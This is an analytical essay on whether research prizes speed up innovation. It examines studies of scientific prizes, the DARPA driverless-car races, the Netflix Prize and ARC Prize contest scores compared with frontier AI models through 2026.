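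Jin and colleagues call the link between prizes and growth non-causal. A prize committee may recognise a promising topic before its publication counts show it, and such a topic would have outgrown its matches even without a prize. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compares prizewinners with similar scientists who did not win. The two groups were about equally innovative early in their careers, but the winners began to pull ahead roughly five years before the prize, and the gap peaked in the year they won. Committees apparently choose people who are already on the rise. If they choose topics the same way, some of the 40% would have happened without the prizes.

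Prizes can also draw attention away from related work. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied 393 biomedical scientists who were appointed Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, which is one of the highest honours for American life scientists in mid-career. They followed older papers by other people on subjects close to the winners' work, and compared each with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

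Citations to both sets of papers followed almost the same trend until the appointment. Afterwards, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers. The loss was largest for recent papers and absent for papers at least seven years old.

The winners do not seem to have gained all of this lost attention. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found that citations to the winners' own earlier papers rose only slightly and briefly. Reschke and colleagues suggest that other scientists came to see the area as the winner's territory and worked a little further away. As evidence, they found that most of the missing citations would have come from papers on nearly the same subject. In little-cited fields, however, a prize brought more attention to the neighbours as well.

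A 7% fall in citations does not mean that scientists did 7% less work on the subject. An appointment also brings research funding, so the study can't separate the effect of the honour from that of the money. The study is still better evidence of cause than the comparison of topics, because the citation trends were very similar beforehand and diverged just when the institute announced its choice.

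These results can both be true because the studies measure different things. Jin and colleagues count everyone who publishes on a broad topic after the prize, while Reschke and colleagues follow older papers very close to the winner's own. A topic can attract many newcomers who cite those older papers less often. Both studies also suggest that prizes help young or obscure areas most, since topics grew more when the winning research was recent.

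### Where the leverage figures come from

The claim that entrants spend 2 to 50 times the purse comes from a short list of examples that Kudymowa and colleagues gathered from other publications. The highest figure is for a robot-car race run by the US military. One source on the list gives a ratio of 40 for the Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for private spaceflight that a team won in 2004. Another gives a ratio of 10, as do Brunt and colleagues, who report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million. Since estimates for this one prize differ by a factor of four, the range as a whole can't be very reliable.

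The examples also measure different things. The figure of 2 to 9 for the Shell Springboard Prize is entrants' spending divided by the total cost of the competition, which is normally more than the purse. For the English farm prizes, Brunt and colleagues compared the prizes with the sale price of one machine, which doesn't establish leverage or support the list's claim that development costs were three times the cash award.

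The published figures are probably too high for a typical contest. Kudymowa and colleagues warn that researchers may have been less likely to study prizes that attracted few entrants or little publicity, and contests that drew little spending also leave little to write about.

Dividing by the purse also leaves out what the sponsor spends on running the contest. Kudymowa and colleagues quote an expert on cultural prizes who says a $50,000 award can cost $500,000 or more to run, including publicity and administration. The farm prizes had a similar ratio. The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, while its cash prizes averaged about £200 a year over the century. If running a contest costs ten times the purse, entrants who spend ten times the purse have spent no more than the sponsor.

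A more serious problem is that leverage can greatly overstate additionality. Suppose teams spend $100 million competing for a $10 million purse, but had already planned to spend $60 million of it on the same goal. Additionality is then 40%. If they took $25 million of the remaining $40 million from their other research projects, only $15 million is new research spending. The leverage is 10, but new research spending is only 1.5 times the purse.

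Some of the new spending may achieve little. Challenge Works summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright in which rivals repeat each other's work and hide their interim findings, so their combined spending can exceed the value of the winning solution. High leverage, which sponsors often present as a success, could therefore indicate waste.

Sponsors also can't assume that leverage will stay the same if they offer more money. In the farm contests, doubling the prize money raised entries by 7% over the whole century. If each entrant to a modern contest spent the same as before, a similar response would cut leverage from 10 to just over 5. A small, prestigious prize may have high leverage mainly because it is small.

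### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measures how much sooner an invention arrived, but the farm results allow a rough estimate. If inventors produced 8% more patents than usual in a show year, they did about 29 extra days' worth of patenting. Counterfactual acceleration would be about a month at most if progress in farm machinery kept pace with the number of patents, and close to zero if inventors had only delayed patenting inventions they already had.

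A month would matter in AI, but there is little reason to expect the same percentage there. None of these studies covers a field where a few firms already spend thousands of times the sponsor's money on the same goal. Suppose people outside the frontier laboratories do 5% of the work on some AI capability, and a prize raises their output by 40%, as much as prizewinning scientific topics grew in ten years. Total work on that capability then rises by only 2%. A prize could have a larger effect if it led to an unusually good idea, but we can't tell from counts of papers and patents how often contests do that.

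The effect on people who never entered seems more likely to carry over to AI. Farm prizes were associated with more patents among non-entrants, and frontier laboratories similarly now report ARC scores without competing for the money. This effect may be weaker today because laboratories hear from their customers constantly, while a plough maker in 1860 had few ways to learn what farmers across the country wanted. Brunt and colleagues suggest that prizes may have become less useful as signals when communications improved.

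Khan's adverse selection also has a close parallel in the ARC Prize. Entrants must give their code away, so anyone with a method worth more than the prize has a reason to keep it secret or take it to a laboratory. A rule meant to spread ideas may therefore discourage people from entering their most valuable ones. Students and academics may mind less, since they often want to publish anyway.

The Royal Society of Arts once offered a prize for ironmaking, which failed. Robert Dossie, a supporter of the society, explained in 1768 that only the owners of large ironworks could do what the prize required, and that they had "infinitely greater inducements than the sum offered" (quoted in Khan). Those owners were roughly equivalent to today's frontier laboratories, and Dossie's explanation fits contests that require a frontier-scale training run well. It applies much less to contests for methods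 that a student can test on one rented computer.

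## The driverless-car and Netflix contests

Two contests are closer to modern AI than prizes for ploughs are. The US military ran races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and Netflix ran a contest for better film recommendations from 2006 to 2009. The races are a favourite example among people who run prizes, and *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) credits the entrants with developing driverless cars. The races probably sped up the development of driverless cars, but under conditions that mostly do not hold for frontier AI.

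### Three races

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to run without crews by 2015. Two years later, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, then offered $1 million for the vehicle that drove itself fastest along a 142-mile desert route, provided it finished in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off in March 2004. The best one got about seven miles, so nobody won the money.

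DARPA doubled the purse and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had received 195 applications, 160 from new teams. Of the 23 vehicles that started, all but one went farther than the best vehicle of 2004, and five finished, one of them after stopping overnight. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University. The event cost DARPA $7.8 million on top of the purse.

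The Urban Challenge of November 2007 moved the contest to a mock city on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Teams had six hours to drive 60 miles for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Boss, won in just over four hours, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech.

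The 2007 race was partly a grant programme. DARPA gave eleven teams up to $1 million each, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* by PAVE, one of the unfunded teams. Those grants could have totalled three times the prize money. Congress had also declined to renew DARPA's power to pay prizes, so when applications closed for unfunded teams in October 2006, the winners stood to receive only trophies. The Register (2006) reported that the Pentagon approved cash prizes again that December. The total of 89 entries fits the evidence that prestige matters more than cash, although the grants and the fame of the 2005 race must have attracted some teams.

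Going from seven miles to 132 in 19 months was a striking change from the slow progress before the races. Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize, told Physics Today that the Defense Department had spent well over $200 million on autonomous vehicles between 1980 and 2000 with very little success. His comparison makes the prize look more effective than it was, because the racers built on earlier research. Carnegie Mellon, which took second and third place in 2005, had worked on driverless vehicles since the 1980s, much of that time with military money. The teams also benefited from high-resolution aerial photographs that had only recently become available. Still, it is hard to believe that so many teams would have got a vehicle across a desert by October 2005 without a race.

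### What the 2005 race did to research

The most careful study of the races is Sigurdson's 2021 economics doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, which Kudymowa and colleagues review at length. Sigurdson followed more than 1,600 scientists, including participants in the 2005 race and similar researchers who did not take part, and compared how the two groups' publishing changed after the race (a difference-in-differences design).

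Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct coauthors a year than the comparison group, or about four more on top of 12.8. They worked with both people they already knew and new coauthors, and more often with people from other disciplines. The effects were strongest at prestigious universities. Work with other participants did not drive the increase. Sigurdson suggests that building a car with people from other fields taught researchers to collaborate across disciplines.

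The race may have made participants more productive, which could explain part of the increase in coauthors. They published about two more papers a year than the comparison group's five, or 40% more, so their number of coauthors grew no faster than their number of papers.

The race may also have attracted professors who were about to become more productive anyway. Sigurdson repeated the analysis using only the non-participants who had looked most likely to enter, and again without the researchers from the top teams. The results were broadly similar, though their size and statistical significance varied. These checks help, but they can't correct for ambition or other traits that publication records don't show.

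The ten years after 2005 also include the 2007 race, with its grants, and the arrival of Google's money. Someone who worked on driverless cars in that decade could therefore have found more funding and collaborators even if the 2005 race had taught them nothing. The races deserve credit for the boom if they caused it, but the extra coauthors would then be a result of the boom, not evidence that the races caused it.

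Sigurdson also examined which ideas spread. After the race, participants described their vehicles in a special issue of a robotics journal. Sigurdson took the research these articles cited that was published before DARPA announced the prize, and compared its later citations with those of other robotics research from the same period. Citations to the work the racers had used rose 18% relative to the rest, or 36% counting only journal articles. The standard errors are very large, so the true effect could be much smaller.

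This research predates the prize, so the race can't have produced it. At most, the race showed other researchers which existing ideas worked on a real vehicle. That is fairly direct, if imprecise, evidence that a contest can steer a field. A contest could also speed the field up if people stopped wasting time on worse ideas, but citation counts can't measure by how much.

Neither analysis measures when driverless cars arrived, so neither can show whether the contests made them arrive sooner. A professor could gain four coauthors a year without driverless taxis arriving any sooner.

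### From the desert to Google

The best evidence that the races affected the industry is the later careers of the people who took part. In its October 2010 announcement of its driverless-car project, reproduced in Metasurfing (2010), Google said it had gathered some of the best engineers from the DARPA races. It named Chris Urmson, technical leader of the team that won in 2007; Mike Montemerlo, who led the software work on Stanley; and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle. Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, ran the project. According to New Equipment Digest (2017), all of Thrun's first hires were Urban Challenge veterans, including Dmitri Dolgov, later vice president of engineering at Waymo, the company that Google's project became.

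Several of them later started companies. Urmson co-founded Aurora. Bryan Salesky, who led Carnegie Mellon's software work in 2007, co-founded Argo AI, in which Ford committed to invest up to $1 billion. Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded Zoox, and Levandowski started a driverless-truck company that Uber bought. But Argo closed in 2022 without a large commercial service.

These careers show that Google hired people from the races, but they are weaker evidence that the races created the talent. Montemerlo already had a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon before the first race, and Urmson was a graduate student there. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university on Google's team of about 15, so Google might have found many of the same people by recruiting from one robotics department, even without the races. Levandowski is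 a better example of someone whose career depended on the races. IEEE Spectrum traces his path from the motorcycle, which made him known in robotics, to building Google's first self-driving car.

Unlike a doctorate, though, the races gave even established roboticists several years of practice at making a whole vehicle work, and let employers see who was good at it.

Some of the hardware came from a team that won nothing. Team DAD, run by the founders of the loudspeaker company Velodyne, finished twelfth in the 2005 race after 26 miles. Its car carried a spinning array of 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Velodyne then sold a version of the sensor to other teams, and Urmson's *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes it as one of the main technical advances of the 2007 race. The sensor took more than a million measurements a second, which allowed a car to model its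 surroundings far more precisely than before. Google's first cars carried the same kind of sensor on their roofs.

### How much sooner did driverless cars arrive?

Research on driverless cars predates the races. General Motors exhibited a concept for automated roads at the 1939 World's Fair, and the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns built vehicles that steered by camera in the 1980s. By 1997, Urmson writes, radar and a small neural network had let cars drive thousands of miles. Most of this work faded after a successful highway demonstration that year. Research money moved towards the military, while carmakers slowly turned parts of the technology into driver assistance. Urmson credits the races with re-energising the field, which seems a fair description.

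Larry Burns, who was head of research at General Motors during the 2007 race, gives the boldest estimate of acceleration. He told New Equipment Digest that car executives at the time expected the technology in about 2030 to 2040, and that Google's founders "pulled this industry forward by at least a decade". Burns was by then a paid consultant to Waymo, so he had some reason to be generous. More importantly, he was crediting Google's decision to invest. The races deserve credit for the whole decade only if Google would not have invested without them.

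Some evidence supports this. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, flew in to watch the 2007 final, and Google's driverless-car project began about a year later with a team drawn from the contest. Urmson recalls that in 2003 most roboticists thought the first race was too hard. By 2007, a rich company's leaders could see for themselves that cars could handle simple traffic.

But Google had other reasons to start. Thrun was already working there on Street View, the company's street-level photographs, and Page knew him. Google also had plenty of cash in 2009, when carmakers were cutting research and General Motors was filing for bankruptcy. With its money, maps and interest in computing, Google might well have tried driverless cars a few years later anyway.

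If the project had begun in 2013, soon after neural networks became much better at recognising objects in photographs, it would have started four years late. But it would have had better sensors, faster chips and better software, so it would probably have made up some of the lost time. Driverless taxis might then have arrived two or three years later than they did. These numbers are only an illustration, but an effect of a few years seems easier to defend than an effect of a decade or none at all. It would still be far larger than the hours or days that a prize could save at a frontier laboratory.

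Countries that held no races are a poor comparison because ideas and people crossed borders so easily. In the autumn of 2010, a driverless electric van from the University of Parma completed an 8,000-mile journey from Italy to the World Expo in Shanghai. But the same laboratory had worked on TerraMax, the truck that finished fifth in DARPA's 2005 race, so the journey does not show how the field would have progressed without the races.

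Commercial service took much longer than the races suggested it might. In 2010 Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), and he was right. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened its driverless service to the general public there in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge. DARPA held the races to benefit the military, which missed its 2015 target.

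Most of the work therefore came after the prizes. The 2007 race had a total budget of about $30 million, while Ford's commitment to Argo alone was up to 33 times that. If the races mattered, they did so by helping to persuade people with far more money to start work on driverless cars.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix had a much narrower goal. In October 2006 the company, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict other ratings that Netflix kept secret.

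The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch scored 0.9525 stars. In September 2009, after three years of competition, Netflix awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams. Its score of 0.8567 was a 10.06% improvement on Cinematch, which cut the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

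The end of the Netflix contest shows that one winning team can make little difference. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% mark in late June 2009, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Rivals combined into a team called The Ensemble, passed the mark a month later and tied with the leaders on the final test, but lost because they had submitted their entry 20 minutes later. Without BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, somebody would probably have reached 10% fairly soon, although The Ensemble might have formed more slowly without a leader to beat.

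The method that researchers kept is called matrix factorization. It gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers, which the computer learns from past ratings. One number might turn out to reflect how much a film relies on action, and the matching number how much a customer likes action. The prediction is

predicted rating = μ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ,

where μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵤ is how generously customer *u* tends to rate, *b*ᵢ is how well people tend to like film *i*, and *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the average is 3.6 stars, the customer is 0.3 harsher than most, the film is 0.4 better liked than most and their lists match well enough to add 0.5, the prediction is 4.2 stars.

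Researchers had used related methods before the contest, but these were hard to apply because only about 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film had a rating. In December 2006 an entrant writing as Simon Funk, who was near the top of the rankings, explained on his blog how to learn the lists from the known ratings alone with a short, simple program. Other teams quickly built on the idea, and matrix factorization became a standard tool for recommendations. The contest therefore spread a good method, partly because one competitor chose to share it.

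Netflix used some of the results but not the winning system. The team that led after one year had combined 107 models. Netflix's engineers found that two of the methods, matrix factorization and a simple neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, together gave an improvement of about 7.5%, three-quarters of the final gain, and they put both into use. The 2009 winner blended hundreds of models, and the engineers explained in 2012 that its extra accuracy had not seemed worth the effort of running it for customers. The company had also moved towards streaming by then, and it learned more from what people watched than from the star ratings they gave DVDs.

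It is unclear how much of this was due to the $1 million. Netflix's collection of ratings was far larger than any previously made public, and researchers might have used it eagerly without a prize. The contest also had less effect on careers and companies than the races did. Members of one leading team, Gravity, founded a recommendation-software company in Budapest in 2009, but nobody credits the Netflix Prize with starting an industry, because online retailers and Netflix itself already made recommendations.

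### Which conditions hold at the AI frontier

In the early 2000s few people worked on fully driverless vehicles, so a contest could enlarge the field. The teams that reached the 2005 semi-finals had more than 1,000 members in total. Frontier AI already employs many thousands of researchers. The ARC Prize attracts more teams than DARPA's contest did, but their members make up a much smaller share of the people working in their field.

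The difference in spending is even greater. DARPA's $30 million probably made the 2007 race one of the world's largest efforts on fully driverless cars that year. OpenAI spent that much on research every 14 hours in 2025. Google could speed up the arrival of driverless cars by working on them when carmakers were doing very little, but a newcomer to frontier AI would not find a similarly neglected field.

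The Urban Challenge was valuable largely because it turned a goal that experts had considered too difficult into one a company could plan for. Investors do not need a similar demonstration that AI is possible.

This last condition could still hold for particular methods. Laboratories may be neglecting an approach because nobody has shown that it works. If a small team used it to solve a problem that frontier models cannot, laboratories would have a reason to try it. They could fund the follow-up work immediately, whereas the Urban Challenge teams had to wait for Google. The Netflix contest suggests that laboratories would adopt such a method only if it were simple enough to use at scale. An entry that gains its last few points by blending hundreds of models might win a prize without influencing work outside the contest.

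## The ARC Prize and the scores of frontier models

The ARC Prize Foundation scores both contestants and frontier models on its puzzles, so dated results show which group was ahead and when. If ideas from the contest drive frontier AI, contestants should sometimes achieve results before frontier models do. Contestants led for four years on the first version of the benchmark, but they were far behind on the second. On the third, they finished either slightly or far behind, depending on how one tests the frontier models.

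A lead by contestants would not prove that laboratories copied their methods, and contestants with lower scores can still have useful ideas. The methods therefore matter as well as the dates of the scores.

### The puzzles and the contest rules

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, to slide every blue shape down until it touches a red line. Solvers get two attempts, and every puzzle has its own rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas such as object and number that children acquire very early. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people spend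 about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten human testers finished it. For each level that an AI system completes, the score compares its number of moves with a human baseline:

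level score = (human moves / AI moves)².

A system that finishes every level scores 100% if it matches the baseline number of moves and 25% if it takes twice as many. Scores can therefore rise very quickly once a system can finish the games.

Contest entries run on Kaggle with a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. They have no internet access, which shuts out closed models such as Claude and Gemini. A laboratory could still enter a model that it releases openly. Large companies do compete, and a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won in 2025. Contestants can also use closed models to help write their code, because the internet ban applies only while Kaggle scores an entry.

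### Contest scores beside frontier scores

The table compares the best contest scores with the best frontier model scores from about the same time. A dash means no comparable score exists for that date.

| Date | Version | Best contest score | Frontier model, standard test | Frontier model, extra software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | 0% (GPT-3) | – |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 75.7% (o3) | – |
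| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | – | near the maximum since March |

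The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, tried out combinations of hand-written operations, and most contestants used similar methods for the next three years. Frontier models did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The best contestants had reached 53.5% by the end of the 2024 contest. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, passed them with 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

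Frontier models were soon ahead on ARC-AGI-2 as well. When the 2025 contest ended with a best score of 24%, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was listed at 54% when run inside software from the start-up Poetiq that makes a model check and revise its answers. By March 2026, The Decoder described both older versions of the benchmark as effectively saturated, largely because of such software.

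In the contest that closed in November 2026, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's report on ARC Prize 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also describes the test as offline, with hidden puzzles. Contestants therefore reached high scores roughly eight months after systems built on frontier models did, but with code that anyone can use and on a budget of cents per puzzle.

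On ARC-AGI-3, the frontier models that the foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The contest winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. That was higher than GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard test two months before the contest closed, but lower than Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% in December.

### How far the scores are comparable

The 24% and 54% scores on ARC-AGI-2 come from systems with very different budgets. The 2025 contest winner's system cost $0.20 per puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, and Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software cost $31, which is about 155 times the winner's cost and far more than the contest rules allowed. Chollet and colleagues argued that reaching 85% accuracy was by then mainly an engineering problem, while doing it cheaply still required new ideas. If they were right, a less accurate system can still contain the more interesting idea.

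The two groups also face different puzzles. Contestants' final scores come from a fully private set. Frontier models are tested on a "semi-private" set, because testing a closed model means sending the puzzles to its maker's servers, where they could leak. Contest standings also use the semi-private set until the end, so comparing them with the final scores gives a rough idea of how much the choice of set matters. At one point in 2025, the standings had the ARChitects at 16.94% and Guillermo Barbadillo at 11.94%. Their final private scores were 16.53% and 6.53%. Both may have changed their systems in between, but a five-point difference between a contestant and a frontier model clearly doesn't mean much, while a 30-point difference does.

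Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend most on the software around the model. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.35% for the same model, using software that makes it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, were the same in all three cases.

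The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can design software specifically for them. The foundation says it will never put scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. But the effect of software is just as clear on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning between moves. The run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

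Contestants write their own software, so it is fairer to compare Tufa Labs' 72.56% with the score of a frontier model that also has suitable software. By December, such a model had scored 100%, which puts the contestants about 27 points behind instead of nine. But Tufa Labs had to run everything offline on Kaggle's hardware, while a frontier run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September is also hard to interpret. Because the formula squares efficiency, a model that finished every level would score 7.8% if it used about 3.6 times as many moves as the human baseline, and 62.7% if it used about 1.3 times as many, which sounds less dramatic. GPT-5.6 Sol failed many levels, so the real improvement was larger than that. The standard software may also have changed. In April the foundation described a test that carried the model's whole reply forward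 to the next move, and in September it described one that carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. If so, some of the rise came from the test rather than the model.

### Did laboratories borrow from the contest?

Of the contest's ideas, test-time training is the most likely to have helped the laboratories. Before answering a puzzle, the system trains briefly on that puzzle's own examples, which adjusts its weights to the puzzle's rule. The method produced the top contest scores in 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 result came just before o3 overtook the contestants.

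OpenAI's o3 uses a different method from the contest winners', although the order of events suggests a link. Reasoning models such as o3 write out a long chain of intermediate steps without changing their weights. OpenAI released the first version of o1, o3's predecessor, in September 2024, before the 2024 contest ended, so the winners' published code can't have been the source of this approach. The approach also doesn't resemble the brute-force search that dominated the earlier contests.

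Chollet and colleagues see a closer relationship, because they count both methods as "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves an answer or a program using some signal of how good it is. In Jeremy Berman's 2025 entry to the paper track, for example, a language model proposes many possible rules in plain English, checks them against the puzzle's examples and revises them. Frontier models do something similar in their private reasoning. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), while the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

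This category is too broad to show that one group learned from the other. Two teams could easily arrive separately at a strategy as obvious as trying something, checking it and trying again. Some contest designs are also so specific to grids that a laboratory would have little use for them. For example, the ARChitects came second in 2025 partly by building a model designed to track two-dimensional position.

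The foundation expects the best outside ideas to end up in commercial models. Its precedent is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper traces this practice from DeepMind research that used OpenAI's GPT-3, through internal projects at OpenAI, to o1. This is a fair example of a laboratory adopting an outside idea, but the idea came from another frontier laboratory and no contest was involved.

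Laboratories clearly did train on the puzzles themselves. Chollet's statement, in which he acknowledged this for o3, said that OpenAI had used the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to train the version the foundation tested. OpenAI staff said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data, and that they had done no other work aimed at ARC. The foundation later found signs of ARC training data in Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store each colour as a digit, such as 3 for green. The foundation gave the model only the digits and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning included the right colour names. Google's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, though the foundation couldn't tell whether Google had trained on it deliberately.

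Training on such puzzles can raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program can verify. Such training could also teach a model some general reasoning, but nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the puzzles, which would settle the question. Even if the puzzles improved reasoning a lot, much of the improvement would be due to the benchmark rather than the prize, because Chollet had published the first puzzles before anyone offered money for solving them.

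There is some evidence that ideas from ARC research are moving into commercial software. Strands Agents, a toolkit for developers who build AI agents, reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a design that builds on PRO-LONG, a published piece of ARC-AGI-3 research. The system keeps a full log of the game outside the model and looks up only the parts it needs. In PRO-LONG's tests, this used a sixth to a quarter as many paid tokens as two specialised ARC-AGI-3 systems with similar scores. The paper that won first prize in the 2026 contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, takes a similar approach. A method like this could plausibly help an agent with any long task. So far, though, it improves the software around a model rather than the model itself, and developers were already looking for ways to manage long histories.

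Laboratories say little about how they train their models, and the contest's licences let them use winners' code without telling anyone. The lack of clear signs of borrowing is therefore only weak evidence that they borrowed nothing. Still, without such signs, nobody outside the laboratories can identify a contest entry that improved a particular frontier model.

### What contestants took from laboratories

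Evidence of influence in the other direction, from AI companies' models to prize entries, is much easier to find. The three leading agents in the first mid-season round of the 2026 contest all ran on free models from Alibaba or Google. According to ARC Prize, two of the agents were also developed from an official starter template for GPT-OSS-120B, a free OpenAI model.

Closed models also help contestants. Poetiq's 54% depended on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on its own. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 entry built around a solver with no neural network, though Case and Danger credit Anthropic's Claude models with helping on the code and research. Their solver scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with the code that NVIDIA's team published after winning in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVIDIA's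 team had built on the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024. The open-code rule evidently spreads ideas among contestants.

Contestants made some of their progress without large companies' models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper prize with a network of only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's network had 76,000 parameters, used no training data beyond the puzzle it was solving, and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. A year later, by Faisal's account, another small network, with 76 million parameters and no pretraining, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which is higher than the 2025 contest winner's score. Its builders may have had help from AI assistants, however.

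Small networks trained from scratch therefore improved a good deal in a year, but they were still far from 91.25%. All the winning code is public, so researchers should be able to measure how much of the remaining gap is due to better open models. They could run the 2025 winner's code with the best open model of late 2026, and run 2026 entries that rely on a pretrained model with a 2025 model instead. If the old code scored 80% with a new model, the companies that released the models would deserve most of the credit for the rise since 2025, but if it stayed near 30%, the credit would belong to the contestants' methods.

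First prize in the ARC-AGI-2 contest also grew, from $25,000 in 2025 to $425,000 in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The larger prize may have drawn better entrants or more effort, and the best contest score rose from 24% to 91%. But in the same year, frontier models went from under 1% to 81% on ARC-AGI-3 without being eligible for any of the money. Since both groups improved so fast at once, a shared cause such as better base models and better coding assistants seems more likely than the larger prize.

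General progress in AI explains most of the table fairly well, and contestants benefited from it largely because companies released good models. It is a weaker explanation for why contestants were ahead until late 2024. They had methods that worked on these puzzles when frontier laboratories did not, so the laboratories could have copied them. The laboratories then overtook the contestants with a different method.

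### The claim to have catalysed progress

ARC Prize wrote in its analysis of the 2025 contest that ARC had "catalyzed several now open-source refinement approaches". Read literally, this claim is modest and probably true. Berman and others designed their systems for ARC puzzles, published them under the contest's rules and won prizes for them. Without ARC they might have built something similar for another problem, but these particular programs probably would not exist.

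The foundation also says its 2024 benchmark pinpointed the arrival of AI reasoning systems, and ARC Prize (2026) wrote that earlier versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". Scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when reasoning models appeared, which supports the claim about tracking. But a benchmark can track progress without causing it, so these scores don't show that the prize accelerates the discovery of AGI, the stated goal of the 2026 contest.

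To show that the prize sped up frontier AI, the foundation would need to trace a method from a contest entry into a frontier model whose developers were not about to find it themselves. The method would also have to improve the model on work other than coloured grids, such as programming. Most of this evidence is in laboratories' internal records. One engineer's account of reading the winning paper in December and trying its method in January would be stronger evidence than another year of rising scores.

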